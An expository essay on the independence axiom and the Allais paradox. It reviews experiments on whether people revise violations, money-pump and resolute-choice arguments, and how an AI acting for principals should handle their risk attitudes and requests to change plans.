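Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky ran the classic experiment in 1974. Their 29 subjects answered Allais's and Ellsberg's problems, read an argument against their answers, and answered again. Few changed their minds, and violating the sure-thing principle remained the most common response to Allais's problem. But no money depended on the answers, and 29 people are too few to conclude much from.

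In 2024 Humphrey and Kruse repeated the experiment with 147 subjects from the University of Osnabrück and real payments. They presented two choices as draws from 100 tickets. In each choice, tickets 26 to 100 paid the same under both options. Subjects who had violated the sure-thing principle then read Savage's case for obeying it. Those who had obeyed it read Allais's case for taking the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. Everyone then chose again.

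About 41% of the subjects violated the principle before reading the arguments, and about 41% did so afterwards, but many individuals had switched. Of the 60 original violators, 32 now obeyed the principle, while 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it now violated it. At first the violations were split about equally between Allais's choices and the opposite ones, but afterwards 50 of the 61 were Allais's. Hardly anyone has a good argument for the opposite violation, and most of the people who had started with it gave it up. Savage's argument had more mixed success with those who had made Allais's choices, of whom 17 kept them and 16 switched to obeying the principle.

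The total stayed the same only because almost equal numbers of people switched each way. If people who read no argument would have repeated their first answers, Humphrey and Kruse would have cut violations to 19% by arguing only with the violators, or raised them to 63% by arguing only with those who obeyed. An AI that explains the sure-thing principle only to principals who violate it would get the lower figure, and might wrongly take it as proof that people accept the principle on reflection.

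Savage's argument persuaded 53% of its readers and Allais's persuaded 36%. Some subjects may have switched just to please the experimenters, but if that were the main reason, the two arguments should have worked equally well. In a separate experiment, Kruse also found that people switched about as often after reading both arguments as after reading only the opposing one. In 2025 Humphrey and Kruse reported further evidence that violations often persist after people read Savage's argument.

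### Letting a rule make the choice

An argument from an experimenter carries authority, so Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people what they thought of the axioms before showing them any violation. Their 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, saw each axiom as a rule about coloured circles, which stood for unspecified lotteries paying up to $30. Under the independence rule, anyone who picks one lottery over another also gets the mixture containing the first when the experimenter mixes each with the same third lottery. Subjects could have such a choice made by the rule or make it themselves, and one of their decisions determined what they earned.

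On average, about 85% of people accepted each axiom, and 83% accepted independence. To check that people weren't accepting everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that reverses a person's choice once the third lottery is mixed in. Only about 10% accepted these.

The subjects then chose among lotteries that earlier researchers had used to provoke violations. Of those who had accepted independence, 75% violated it at least once. In general, people who had accepted an axiom were no less likely to violate it than people who hadn't. When subjects violated an axiom they had accepted, they were shown the axiom beside the choices that broke it. They could drop the axiom, change the choices, do both or leave everything as it was. Nielsen and Rehbeck later tested independence on 500 more people online.

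| Rule accepted and then violated | Conflicts | Left as it was | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms, laboratory | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Opposite of independence, laboratory | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% |

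In the few remaining cases, subjects did something else, such as changing their choices but still breaking the rule. Across all six axioms, subjects changed their choices more than three times as often as they dropped the rule, and Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the subjects' own standards. The result is weaker for independence. Laboratory subjects who saw that they had violated it kept their choices 63% of the time, either dropping the rule or doing nothing.

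*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the data one axiom at a time, comparing each axiom with its opposite. If people change their choices just as readily to fit the opposite, the changes may show only that they like their answers to match. Subjects changed their choices to fit transitivity in 66% of conflicts, and never did so for its opposite. The paper also tested the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is a different axiom from independence. Under this axiom, someone who picks a lottery from a set of three should also pick it when one of the others is removed. Subjects changed their choices to fit it in 78% of conflicts, against 14% for its opposite. The paper confirmed this effect in a new experiment with 451 people, although it was smaller.

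For independence they found no reliable difference, and the online figures in the table are both 31%. The online study had nearly 700 conflicts, so a small sample is unlikely to be the only reason. The 47% that Nielsen and Rehbeck report for all six axioms together is therefore a poor guide to what people think of independence.

Leaving a violation of independence unresolved is only weak evidence that someone rejects the axiom. Bayle and colleagues sometimes interpret the result as rejection, but they also suggest that people may not see the violation, because the axiom involves mixtures of lotteries, which are hard to think about. The results for stochastic dominance favour the second explanation. More subjects accepted dominance than any other rule (90%), yet subjects left 49% of their conflicts with it unresolved.

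The more reflective subjects were also less likely to side with independence. The online participants took a test of questions with tempting wrong answers. When their choices conflicted with the rule, those who scored below average changed their choices in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. For those who scored above average, the figures were 27% and 30%. This is only a correlation, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that careful thought leads people to expected utility.

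### A similar experiment with the opposite result

Herweg and colleagues redesigned the experiment and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested four axioms on 237 people in Bonn, including dominance, transitivity and branch independence. Branch independence says that changing a prize that both options share, as Allais did on tickets 12 to 100, should not change which option a person prefers. They didn't test independence in its general form, but branch independence is the part of it that choosing A and D violates.

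Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and changing their choices to obey it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still violating it. Some cases fitted neither description. About 70% of the 240 that fitted one were intentional. For branch independence, 58 of 64 were intentional. Nielsen and Rehbeck had seen only 22 conflicts over that axiom. Subjects changed their choices in 55% of them, and nobody simply dropped the axiom.

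Several differences in design could explain the gap. Herweg and colleagues left out the perverse rules, since almost any sensible axiom looks attractive next to its opposite. They called each axiom a "choice assistant" instead of a rule. They also let subjects review all their choices under an axiom together, including those that obeyed it, and used lotteries in which people had a reason to violate the axioms if they wanted to avoid regret. Only 40% of their subjects initially accepted branch independence, compared with 82% of Nielsen and Rehbeck's. Because they made these changes together, it is unclear how much each contributed to the lower figure.

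Herweg and colleagues separately tested two differences between their study and Nielsen and Rehbeck's. The first was how the lotteries were displayed. The main experiment showed which prizes each option would pay on the same draw, so subjects could see what they might regret. Another 112 people saw plain lists of prizes and chances, as Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects had, and 86.5% of their clear violations of branch independence were still intentional. The second difference, whose answers counted, mattered much more. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied revisions only by people who had already accepted an axiom. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their own data in the same way, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom, and for branch independence it fell from 90.6% to 62.5%.

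Each way of counting favours one side. Leaving out people who rejected the axiom from the start removes those most likely to agree with Allais. Including them means that someone who turned down the choice assistant, violated the axiom and then changed nothing is counted as violating it intentionally, though a tired or confused person would do the same. In about 90% of cases, people never changed their view of the axiom. Herweg and colleagues reply that people with intentional violations had changed their view in 29% of cases, against 3% for those with mistakes, so the first group can't all have been too tired to respond. This is a fair answer for the 29%, but the rest had rejected the axiom from the start, and their answers don't show whether they had understood it.

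### Two descriptions of one decision

If independence is too complicated for people to judge, an experimenter can break it into simpler parts. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) divides it into six axioms, each of which says that two descriptions of a decision should lead to the same choice. One is the familiar assumption about two-stage lotteries.

The subjects were 596 students at Cornell University, who chose between imaginary investments that would determine their yearly income in retirement. Every risk was a 50% or 25% chance. When a student chose differently under two descriptions, the computer showed both on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way in both or differently. The student could then change either choice, both or neither.

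Among the 237 students who came back for a second session a few weeks later, inconsistent choices fell from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%, and cyclical choices fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. The students revised 46% of their inconsistent pairs of choices, but only 1.9% of the consistent pairs that the computer also asked them to reconsider. So they weren't changing answers just because the computer had asked. They may still have made the changes to look consistent, since that aim would also have led them to leave consistent answers alone.

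The results for one of the six axioms are better evidence that the students weren't just trying to look consistent. In one version of the problem, a student has reached 50 and must choose between $72,000 a year for certain and an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000. One screen shows only this choice. Another also shows, in grey, what can no longer happen, including the higher incomes that better luck would have brought and the safe $100,000 a year that the student could have chosen at 35. Under the axiom, the grey part should make no difference. Benjamin and colleagues found that violations of this axiom didn't decline, even after students reconsidered their choices repeatedly. Students who only wanted to look consistent should have corrected these violations too.

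This exception also fits the idea that some people make Allais's choices because they mind having missed a sure million. They too care about something that could have happened and didn't. If so, the simpler axioms help show which claim they reject. A principal could agree that only the overall chances in a gamble matter, reject the claim that missed possibilities are irrelevant, and so have no reason to give up A and D.

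Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the variance of the random errors in the students' choices fell by 70%, but they found no systematic change in how much risk the students were willing to take. The estimate is rough and assumes that the students had expected-utility preferences underneath the errors. Still, the result suggests that helping people to be consistent need not make them more willing to take risks. The 2001 correction, by contrast, can make an AI accept gambles that its principal would refuse.

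The evidence is less direct for Allais's own problem. The students were about 21 on average, the retirement incomes were imaginary, and nobody was asked to compare a certainty with a 99% chance.

### Asking before correcting

An AI could try to detect mistakes without asking its principal to reconsider. Bernheim and colleagues call a choice improvable if someone with the same information, full knowledge of the chooser's aims and a perfect ability to pursue them would choose differently. They look for such choices using comprehension checks, confidence ratings and riskless tasks, but these methods give conflicting results on the common-ratio effect. The effect is an error only according to the riskless tasks, and its absence is an error according to the confidence ratings.

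The disagreement is less surprising given how many ways a choice can go wrong. A person may misunderstand the options, or understand them and still fail to find the best one. A person may also understand the options and choose the one that best serves their aim, but have an aim that others think misguided. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that any evidence could prove this last kind of choice a mistake. A principal who understands the tickets, can do the arithmetic and still wants A may be making that kind of choice.

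They also argue that wrongly flagging a sound choice is worse than missing a mistake, especially when the flag will lead to overruling someone. Another test may catch a missed mistake, but failing one test is enough to get a sound choice discarded. Suppose 20 of a principal's 100 choices are improvable, and a test catches half of them but also flags one in ten of the others. An AI that corrected every flagged choice would change 18, including 8 that were sound.

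Asking the principal to reconsider reduces this danger, because the principal decides what counts as a mistake. But to ask fairly, an AI that presents Savage's argument to principals who chose A and D should also present Allais's argument to those who chose A and C or B and D. Otherwise it will steadily move its principals towards expected utility, whether or not the axiom is justified.

The AI shouldn't treat a principal's agreement with an axiom in the abstract as permission to apply it to their choices. Most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects accepted independence, but they usually let their choices stand when they saw a conflict. Before relying on either the agreement or the choices, the AI could ask the principal to explain in their own words what each option pays, and go through the argument in small steps, as Benjamin and colleagues did. It could also occasionally ask whether the principal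 wants to revise choices that are already consistent. A principal who revises those too may be following the AI's hints instead of correcting mistakes.

An AI should save these questions for decisions important enough to justify the effort. Some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects had to pay $1 to choose for themselves instead of using a rule, so they accepted more rules and had more conflicts to resolve. They left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved and 65% of their last, probably because they were getting tired. An AI should not treat a tired principal's silence as agreement with a correction.

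If the principal still accepts the axiom and still wants A and D, the AI has found a conflict but not an error. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that people can reasonably like a general rule and make an exception in a particular case. The AI should follow the choices, since the principal kept them after seeing the objection.

A principal who does want to be consistent still has to decide which of the original choices was the mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment let people who wanted to follow the rule pick from all the pairs of choices that satisfied it. An AI could do the same by offering the principal both A with C and B with D.

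## Whether breaking independence leads to avoidable losses

A principal may understand the case for independence and still want A and D. Defenders of the axiom have another argument for such a person, which doesn't depend on finding the axiom attractive. They argue that, because choices often come in stages, someone who violates independence will sometimes pay for things they could have kept for free, and so do badly by their own standards.

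### The same choice before and after a draw

Suppose the example principal has an 89% chance of receiving $1 million. Otherwise they must choose between $1 million and the lottery L, a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Planning to take the million guarantees them $1 million, which is option A. Planning to take L gives them the same overall chances as option B.

| When the principal compares the plans | Take the $1 million | Take L |
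|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | 1 | 0.9901 |
| On reaching the choice | 1 | 1.65 |

Beforehand, the principal wants the safe plan, but if the choice comes up, they want the gamble, because L on its own is worth 2 × (10/11)² = 1.65. They learn nothing surprising in between, since they always knew the choice might come up.

A naive chooser adopts the plan that looks best now without asking whether they will carry it out. This principal plans to take the safe million, but takes L when the choice comes up, and so ends up with B, which they ranked below A. If the principal starts with B, they will pay a dealer, say, $5,000 to exchange it for A. If the choice then comes up, they will pay the dealer again to exchange the million for L. They are then back to the gamble they started with, having paid both fees. Philosophers call this a money pump.

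A sophisticated chooser predicts what they will do later and plans around it. They know that leaving the choice open amounts to having B, so they will pay to have L removed before the draw, up to $9,900 if utility rises evenly between $0 and $1 million. The payment makes sense given the prediction, but they could have kept the whole million by paying nothing and turning L down.

Other people who choose A and D may have no trouble with this draw. Someone with Tversky and Kahneman's median weights, for whom $1 million has 0.8 of the utility of $5 million, prefers the sure million to L both before and after. They have trouble with the draw in which the 89% chance pays nothing. Beforehand they prefer the gamble, which gives them D, but if they reach the choice, they prefer the sure million. Anyone who chooses A and D has a conflict in one draw or the other, unless they value L and the million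 equally.

### Hammond's argument

The economist Peter Hammond turned this conflict into a general argument for the axiom in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988). His argument relies on two main ideas, which later writers usually state as follows.

- Dynamic consistency: people carry out the plan they preferred at the start.
- Consequentialism: on reaching a choice, people judge the options only by what is still possible, as if the choice had been the whole problem all along.

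Suppose someone prefers p to q, and will face a choice between them with probability α and get r otherwise. By consequentialism, they will take p if the choice comes up. By dynamic consistency, they must also have preferred the plan of taking p beforehand. So they prefer αp + (1 − α)r to αq + (1 − α)r, as independence requires.

Hammond used the labels differently. Grilo (2026), in a post also called *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, gives an AI-written summary of Hammond's argument, and Hammond called the summary very good. In the summary, "consistency" means treating the rest of a decision tree as a fresh problem, and "consequentialism" means that if two trees offer the same consequences, the person's choices must lead to the same ones in both. If these hold for every finite tree, preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence. Adding continuity gives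 expected utility. Completeness comes partly from assuming that the person always finds some option acceptable, so the theorem can't distinguish someone who finds two options equally good from someone who can't compare them and picks arbitrarily.

The argument also assumes that only the overall chances in a two-stage lottery matter. Someone who values the last stage first and works backwards can reject this assumption and avoid the conflict. The example principal would then value L at 1.65 and the plan of taking it at 1 + 0.65 × 0.11² = 1.008, which is slightly more than 1, so they would plan to gamble and then do so. But they would still choose A over B when shown the overall chances, so an AI would have to know whether to use the two-stage description or the overall chances.

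### Sticking to the plan

The better-known way out is to reject consequentialism. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argues that people who have run a risk may let it affect what they want next, even if nothing came of it, because they still ran it. His example resembles the one about Ann, Bob and the kidney. A mother with one treat would rather toss a coin for it than give it outright to either of her children, Abigail and Benjamin. Suppose the coin favours Abigail. If the mother considered only what was still possible, she would want to toss again, but she sensibly gives Abigail the treat because Benjamin has had his chance.

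On this view, the principal in the example should keep the 89% chance in the calculation after the draw. The comparison is then still 1 against 0.9901, so they still want the million.

The philosopher Edward McClennen arrived at the same behaviour in a different way in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). His resolute chooser picks the best plan for the whole tree and carries it out, even if they would have chosen differently without the plan. Under either approach, the principal ends up with A, pays nobody, and does better than the sophisticated chooser who paid to remove L.

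*On The Independence Axiom*, the 2026 LessWrong post that recommends dropping the axiom, relies heavily on this point. Hammond showed that independence follows from two premises together, and the post argues that only one of them, dynamic consistency, is needed to avoid exploitation. The post originally said that sophisticated choosers were safe too. Elliott Thornley objected in the comments that a person is money-pumped if they knowingly end up paying for something they could have kept for free, as the principal who pays to remove L does. The author agreed and added a correction, which leaves resolute choice as the post's main defence.

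Most people accept that resolute choice protects against exploitation, but they disagree about whether it is rational. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, because rational action is local rather than global.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, goes further and rejects six versions of resolute choice as replies to money pumps. If the principal takes the million while preferring L, they act against their own preference, which Gustafsson considers irrational. If adopting the plan makes them stop preferring L, they escape the pump by changing their preferences, which doesn't defend the old ones. If the plan makes it impossible to take L, they have used an option that wasn't in the original problem, and someone could charge them for it. They might also care about keeping to plans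 for its own sake, but Gustafsson asks why they would once their reasons for making the plan no longer apply. Experiments suggest that people don't let anyone pump them indefinitely. Gustafsson takes this as a sign that they have learned from the pump, not as an answer to the argument.

Gustafsson also has a good reply to the example of the mother, an appeal to fairness like Broome's in the kidney example. If a treat won in a fair toss is a different outcome from one handed over without a toss, the example doesn't show that the mother cares about what can no longer happen.

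The same reply is harder to use on behalf of the example principal. Suppose they choose A because they mind disappointment. By the disappointment formula used earlier, planning to take L lowers the utility of the million by 0.10 in the 89% case, an average loss of 0.089. In the other 11% of cases, L improves on the million by about 0.72, an average gain of only 0.079. The safe plan is therefore better only because of the case where the choice never comes up. Once the choice has come up, the principal gains nothing by turning L down, so disappointment can explain why they wanted the plan but doesn't give them a reason to keep to it.

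The tree also contains only one real choice. The philosopher Brian Weatherson argues that the questions "what should I do if the choice comes up?" and "it has come up; what should I do?" must then have the same answer, which rules out risk functions like the example principal's. *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory*, a sequel to the LessWrong post, replies that the first question is about a whole gamble and the second about only part of it. The reply is consistent, but it will convince only someone who already thinks the missing part still matters. As the sequel acknowledges, Weatherson doesn't claim that giving different answers leads to a sure loss.

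### Gustafsson's coin toss

Gustafsson's (2020) argument in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* applies directly to Allais's two pairs and works even for someone who finds L and the million equally good. A fair coin decides which pair the principal faces. On heads, they can have B for free or A for a dollar. On tails, they can have C for free or D for a dollar. Someone who clearly prefers A to B and D to C will pay the dollar either way. But before the toss, planning to pay gives the same chances of each prize as planning to take the free options.

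| Plan | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on heads, D on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| B on heads, C on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% |

The principal therefore pays a dollar for the same chances they could have had for free.

The same thing happens with Ellsberg's bets. If the coin lands heads, the principal chooses between red and black, and if it lands tails, between "black or yellow" and "red or yellow". Choosing red on heads and "black or yellow" on tails wins with probability ½ × 1/3 + ½ × 2/3 = ½. Choosing black on heads and "red or yellow" on tails wins with probability ½ × b + ½ × (1 − b) = ½, where b is the fraction of balls that are black, so the chance is the same whatever the urn contains. Someone who pays a dollar each time for the bet with known odds therefore has the same chance of winning as they would have had without paying.

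In the later book, Gustafsson describes a case in which a far-sighted principal also pays. Suppose they hold B if the coin lands heads and C if it lands tails, and a dealer will then offer, for $2, to exchange whichever they hold for the option they prefer. They foresee that they will accept and end up with the same chances less $2. If the dealer offers to cancel the later offer for $1 now, they accept.

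Gustafsson's 2020 argument has four premises.

1. If someone prefers one option to another, they still prefer it after some small enough cost.
2. At each point, they don't follow a plan if they prefer another plan that is available then.
3. They prefer one gamble to another if it offers better prizes with the same probabilities.
4. Rational preferences never force anyone, in any possible situation, to break a requirement of rationality.

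The third premise is safe, because Buchak accepts an even stronger one. A resolute chooser rejects the second, since they prefer the free plan before the toss and keep to it afterward. Oddly, a resolute principal then takes B on heads, although they would have taken A if nobody had tossed a coin. An AI that followed the plan would be choosing B for someone who says they prefer A, and would explain the choice by what that person would have done on tails.

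The fourth premise is also open to doubt. The principal may never meet anyone who offers such a toss, and a possible loss of a dollar seems a weak reason to give up a view about a million. More fundamentally, *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that doing badly in decision trees shows irrationality only in someone who treats gambles purely as ways of getting outcomes. If their attitude to a gamble is part of what they want in its own right, the argument fails. This reply suits a principal who dislikes risking a fortune better than one who cares only about the money they end up with.

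Even if all four premises hold, the coin-toss argument doesn't establish that one should maximize expected utility. Gustafsson illustrates this with an odd theory that has good, neutral and cancelling outcomes. A gamble's value is the chance of a good outcome minus the chance of a cancelling one, or zero if that difference is negative. The theory ranks a good outcome above a neutral one, but if each is mixed half and half with a cancelling outcome, both mixtures are worth zero. It passes the tests that Allais's and Ellsberg's choices fail, yet it violates full independence. To rule it out, Gustafsson must assume completeness, transitivity and a stronger dominance principle. The argument against Allais's and Ellsberg's choices therefore requires weaker assumptions than the argument for maximizing expected utility.

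### Growth rates over time

The LessWrong post also appeals to ergodicity economics, a programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters. Suppose a fair coin raises a person's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. Each toss multiplies wealth by 1.05 on average, but one head and one tail together multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Someone who starts with $100,000 and gets 50 heads in 100 tosses ends up with about $515. The average over all possible runs is more than $13 million, but most of that comes from a few extremely lucky runs. Ergodicity economists therefore recommend maximizing the long-run growth rate instead of average wealth. According to the post, someone who does this is a resolute chooser who violates independence without ending up worse off for it.

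For bets that multiply wealth, maximizing the growth rate means maximizing the average logarithm of wealth. This is often sensible, but as a commenter pointed out, it is expected utility with a logarithmic utility function, so it satisfies independence. In Allais's problems, a person who follows this rule picks B and D if they own more than about ten cents, and A and C if they own less, but never A and D. Their later choices never conflict with their plans, so they don't need to be resolute.

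The post's author replied that the rule is logarithmic only when bets multiply wealth. When bets add or subtract fixed amounts, the rule averages the money, so the ranking of two gambles can depend on the process they are part of. The two rules almost agree when the amounts are small compared with the person's wealth, but averaging can be ruinous when they are large. Someone with $100,000 who repeatedly accepts an even chance of gaining $51,000 or losing $50,000 has a one-in-four chance of having nothing after two bets, so it is hard to see how averaging maximizes their growth rate.

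The post applies the same approach to Ellsberg's urn. If a person stakes a fraction f of their wealth on a bet with a probability p of winning, the growth rate is

g(p) = p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

This function is linear in p, because f is fixed and p enters only as a multiplier. The post mistakenly calls it concave and concludes that uncertainty about p lowers the average growth rate. An urn with an unknown mix that averages one half gives the same average growth as an urn whose mix is known to be one half. The post also says that knowing p would let the person choose a better f. That is a good reason to pay for information about the unknown urn, but not to prefer the known one.

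### Agents that do not update

A more promising idea in the post comes from a 2022 comment by Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher. Garrabrant thinks every argument for expected utility assumes that when you observe something, "you stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently". An updateless agent continues to care about those worlds, and it chooses a policy for every possible observation from the standpoint it had before observing anything. If the example principal were like this, they would still count the 89% case when they reached the choice, and they would take the million.

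This directly rejects consequentialism, and it fits the disappointment calculation, in which the safe plan helps only when the choice never comes up. An updateless principal is willing to give up L for the benefit in that case.

But updatelessness alone doesn't favour A. Another commenter observed that an updateless agent can still have an ordinary utility and maximize its expected value when it picks a policy. *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* similarly distinguishes how an agent scores a gamble from how its choices at different times fit together. Most work on updateless agents changes how the choices fit together and still scores gambles by expected utility. An updateless agent with the example principal's utilities and no weighting function would plan to take L from the start. So Garrabrant's comment removes an objection to choosing A, but it gives no reason to choose A to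 someone who doesn't already want it.

### When the principal asks to switch

An AI acting for the principal can stick to the plan for them, as it could with the bet on Ellsberg's urn. They tell it before the draw to take the million, and it does so if the choice comes up. *Money-Pump Arguments* treats such a device as an extra option, like Odysseus having his crew tie him to the mast, and therefore not as a defence of the preferences themselves. That is a fair point about rationality, but a principal with an AI may have the extra option, and using it could save them $9,900.

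The AI has to be told to do this. If it recalculated the rank-dependent value of the remaining options at every step, as many machine-learning methods would, it would be a naive chooser and would take L without being asked.

The case is difficult when the principal reaches the choice and tells the AI to take L after all. If the AI always obeys such requests, the principal never really had the safe plan, only B, and beforehand they would have paid for an AI that refused. If it refuses, it gives them something worth 1 when they want something worth 1.65. The AI can't settle this by comparing the 0.0099 that the plan gained with the 0.65 that refusing loses, because the first is a difference between whole plans and the second is a difference between only the options left at the choice.

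The later request has a lot in its favour, because the principal will live with the result and the case that made the safe plan attractive has been ruled out. But the AI can predict this request, so before the draw it should tell the principal that they will probably want L if the choice comes up, and ask whether it should refuse. If the principal says yes, they have considered the request and decided against it in advance. If they have only said "take the million", they have given no instruction about changing their mind, so the AI should follow the later request. Where possible, it is better to turn L down irrevocably before the draw, so that the AI never has to refuse someone who is asking for their own money.

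Even an explicit instruction to refuse covers only the situations the principal had in mind. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations*, considers decision trees that grow over time in ways nobody can model in full detail. If the principal has since inherited a fortune, or the chance of winning L has risen to 99%, the old plan was made for a different problem, and the AI should ask again. It may not always be able to tell a real change from an excuse, and when it can't, it is usually safer to err by obeying the new request. For the example principal, abandoning the plan altogether loses about 1% of the value of a million dollars by their original standard, whereas an AI that disbelieves its principal's reasons could keep them from acting on something important.

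The AI also needs to know when the plan began. Suppose two people have the example principal's preferences and have just reached the choice. One asked an AI before the draw to take the million and refuse any later request, while the other hired an AI only after the draw. The first AI takes the million and the second takes L, although both people now have the same options and want the same thing. This difference is acceptable if the first person made the earlier decision. It would be much harder to defend if the AI had only inferred what that person would have planned before the draw and held them to it.

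## Whose attitude to risk an AI should act on

In the examples so far, each principal had their own AI and risked their own money or health. In practice, a company builds one system and runs it for millions of people, and many of the system's choices put someone other than the user at risk. The company has to decide whether the system should be as cautious as the user, the company itself, or the people who will get hurt if things go wrong.

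### Representatives and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to build such an AI. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk, much as the executor of an estate tries to do what the client would have wanted. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer chooses the attitude to risk, or at most lets the user pick one from a menu. Retirement plans already offer menus like this. One broker's most conservative model portfolio would have returned 8.1% a year from 1970 to 2014 and lost 14% at worst, while its most aggressive would have returned 10% a year and lost 44% at worst. The broker's menu had no all-stock portfolio.

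The choice between the two models depends partly on why the user is cautious. Imagine a cautious saver whose adviser stakes the whole retirement fund on one wild bet and wins. The saver has lost nothing if their caution was only a strategy for having enough money, but they have lost something if they object to anyone running such risks with their savings. Clatterbuck and colleagues think the tool model fits caution that is only a strategy, while the proxy model fits caution that includes an objection to the risk itself.

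The case for the tool is weaker than it looks, because it depends on judging the adviser by a result that nobody could foresee. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) also treats caution as a strategy, but holds that when we choose for another person, we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it. Before the bet, the saver has good reason to want their own strategy followed.

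The AI's role matters too. An assistant that answers email and makes appointments in the user's name misrepresents the user if it takes much bigger risks than they would. People don't expect a travel agent to speak for them this way.

Even a proxy needs limits, because developers owe their users a duty of care. Clatterbuck and colleagues call a developer reckless if it knows that a system takes serious risks and does nothing about it, and negligent if it never tested the system, like a driver who never has the brakes checked. They suggest that developers test several levels of caution and publish the track record of each. It is less clear whether a developer should refuse to offer an investment AI that will put all of a user's money into lottery tickets if the user wants that, since refusing would be paternalistic.

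Harm to third parties is a stronger reason for limits. A self-driving car that faithfully copies its user's caution about being late might drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit to maximize the chance of arriving on time, endangering everyone else on the road. One design that Clatterbuck and colleagues list, deference with guardrails, copies the user's attitude to risk unless it is unreasonable. That seems right for risks that fall mainly on the user, but the user's attitude has no special authority over risks to other people.

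Developers can't avoid the problem by asking the user to approve each risk. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars alerted its test driver 0.2 seconds before it hit and killed a pedestrian, and prosecutors charged only the driver. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that approval counts as endorsement only if the user has the time and information to judge what the AI is doing.

### One bet and a hundred

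In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) calls a closely related question the moral proxy problem. An AI that can't itself be morally responsible acts on behalf of some human, but it is often unclear which one. It might stand in for the individual who would otherwise have made the choice, or for the designer or regulator who controls thousands of copies. Thoma argues that when the choice involves risk, the right response depends on which of them the AI stands in for, though one might expect the right response to an emergency to be the same whoever is considering it.

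In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its team to only one of two accidents. The team would certainly save one person at the first, and would have an even chance of saving three people or nobody at the second. The uncertain rescue saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma expects many people to choose the certain one after careful thought, and considers that neither irrational nor immoral. The example principal would also choose the certain rescue, because squaring the probability makes the uncertain one worth only 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 lives. So an AI that stands in for one human coordinator should share this caution, or at least let the coordinator decide how cautious it should be.

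A designer who controls many copies faces something more like 100 such emergencies at once. If the copies always choose the certain rescue, they save 100 people. If they always choose the uncertain one, they save 150 on average. They save fewer than 100 only if 33 or fewer of the attempts succeed, which has a probability of about 0.04%. Thoma concludes that the designer should make each copy risk-neutral.

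The arithmetic is the same for a bet that Samuelson discussed in 1963, an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100.

| | One bet | 100 independent bets |
|---|---|---|
| Average result | +$50 | +$5,000 |
| Chance of losing money overall | 50% | about 0.04% |
| Value to someone who squares probabilities | −$25 | about +$4,150 |

The last row is for a person who values every dollar equally, so a gamble is again worth the average of the worse of two plays. With one bet, the worse play is usually a loss. With 100 bets, two plays of the whole series usually end up close together, and the worse one is only about $850 below the average. A rank-dependent person can therefore refuse one bet and accept 100 without changing their attitude to risk, which someone who maximizes expected utility can't do if they would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series might take them to. So a designer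 can want risk-neutral copies without being any bolder than the users.

The same reasoning applies to one user whose AI makes many small decisions. An AI that checked each bet separately against the user's caution would turn down all 100 and miss a nearly certain gain that the user would want. It should evaluate small, repeated risks together and save the caution for rare, large ones. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that AI could lead even cautious people to behave like expected-utility maximizers by letting them make far more such choices.

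Thoma admits that both answers to the moral proxy problem have drawbacks, as a second example shows. A self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a stumbling pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Over 100,000 such situations, staying kills 300 people on average. Changing lanes kills 200 on average, with only a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250. Designers who make cars stay in lane therefore accept about 100 extra deaths, while those who make cars change lanes take over decisions that used to belong to individuals and leave users to live with the results of choices they would not have made. Sharing the responsibility between users and designers doesn't help, because the car still has to do one or the other.

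Thoma expects many drivers to stay in their lane to rule out killing two people, but ordinary caution may not be enough to explain this. Squaring the probabilities of the better outcomes roughly doubles the weight of both small dangers, so the example principal would change lanes.

### Correlated bets, ruin and different losers

Thoma's calculations assume that the gambles are independent, but copies of one system can share a flaw. If there were a 1% chance that a mistake in the shared software made all 100 bets lose, the chance of losing money overall would rise from 0.04% to just over 1%, and the mistake would lose the full $10,000. Adding more bets would reduce the risk from ordinary bad luck but not the risk from the shared mistake. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention the flash crashes in markets dominated by high-frequency trading as an example of what fast, numerous and correlated systems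 can do. A designer therefore has reason to be cautious about errors that all copies would make together.

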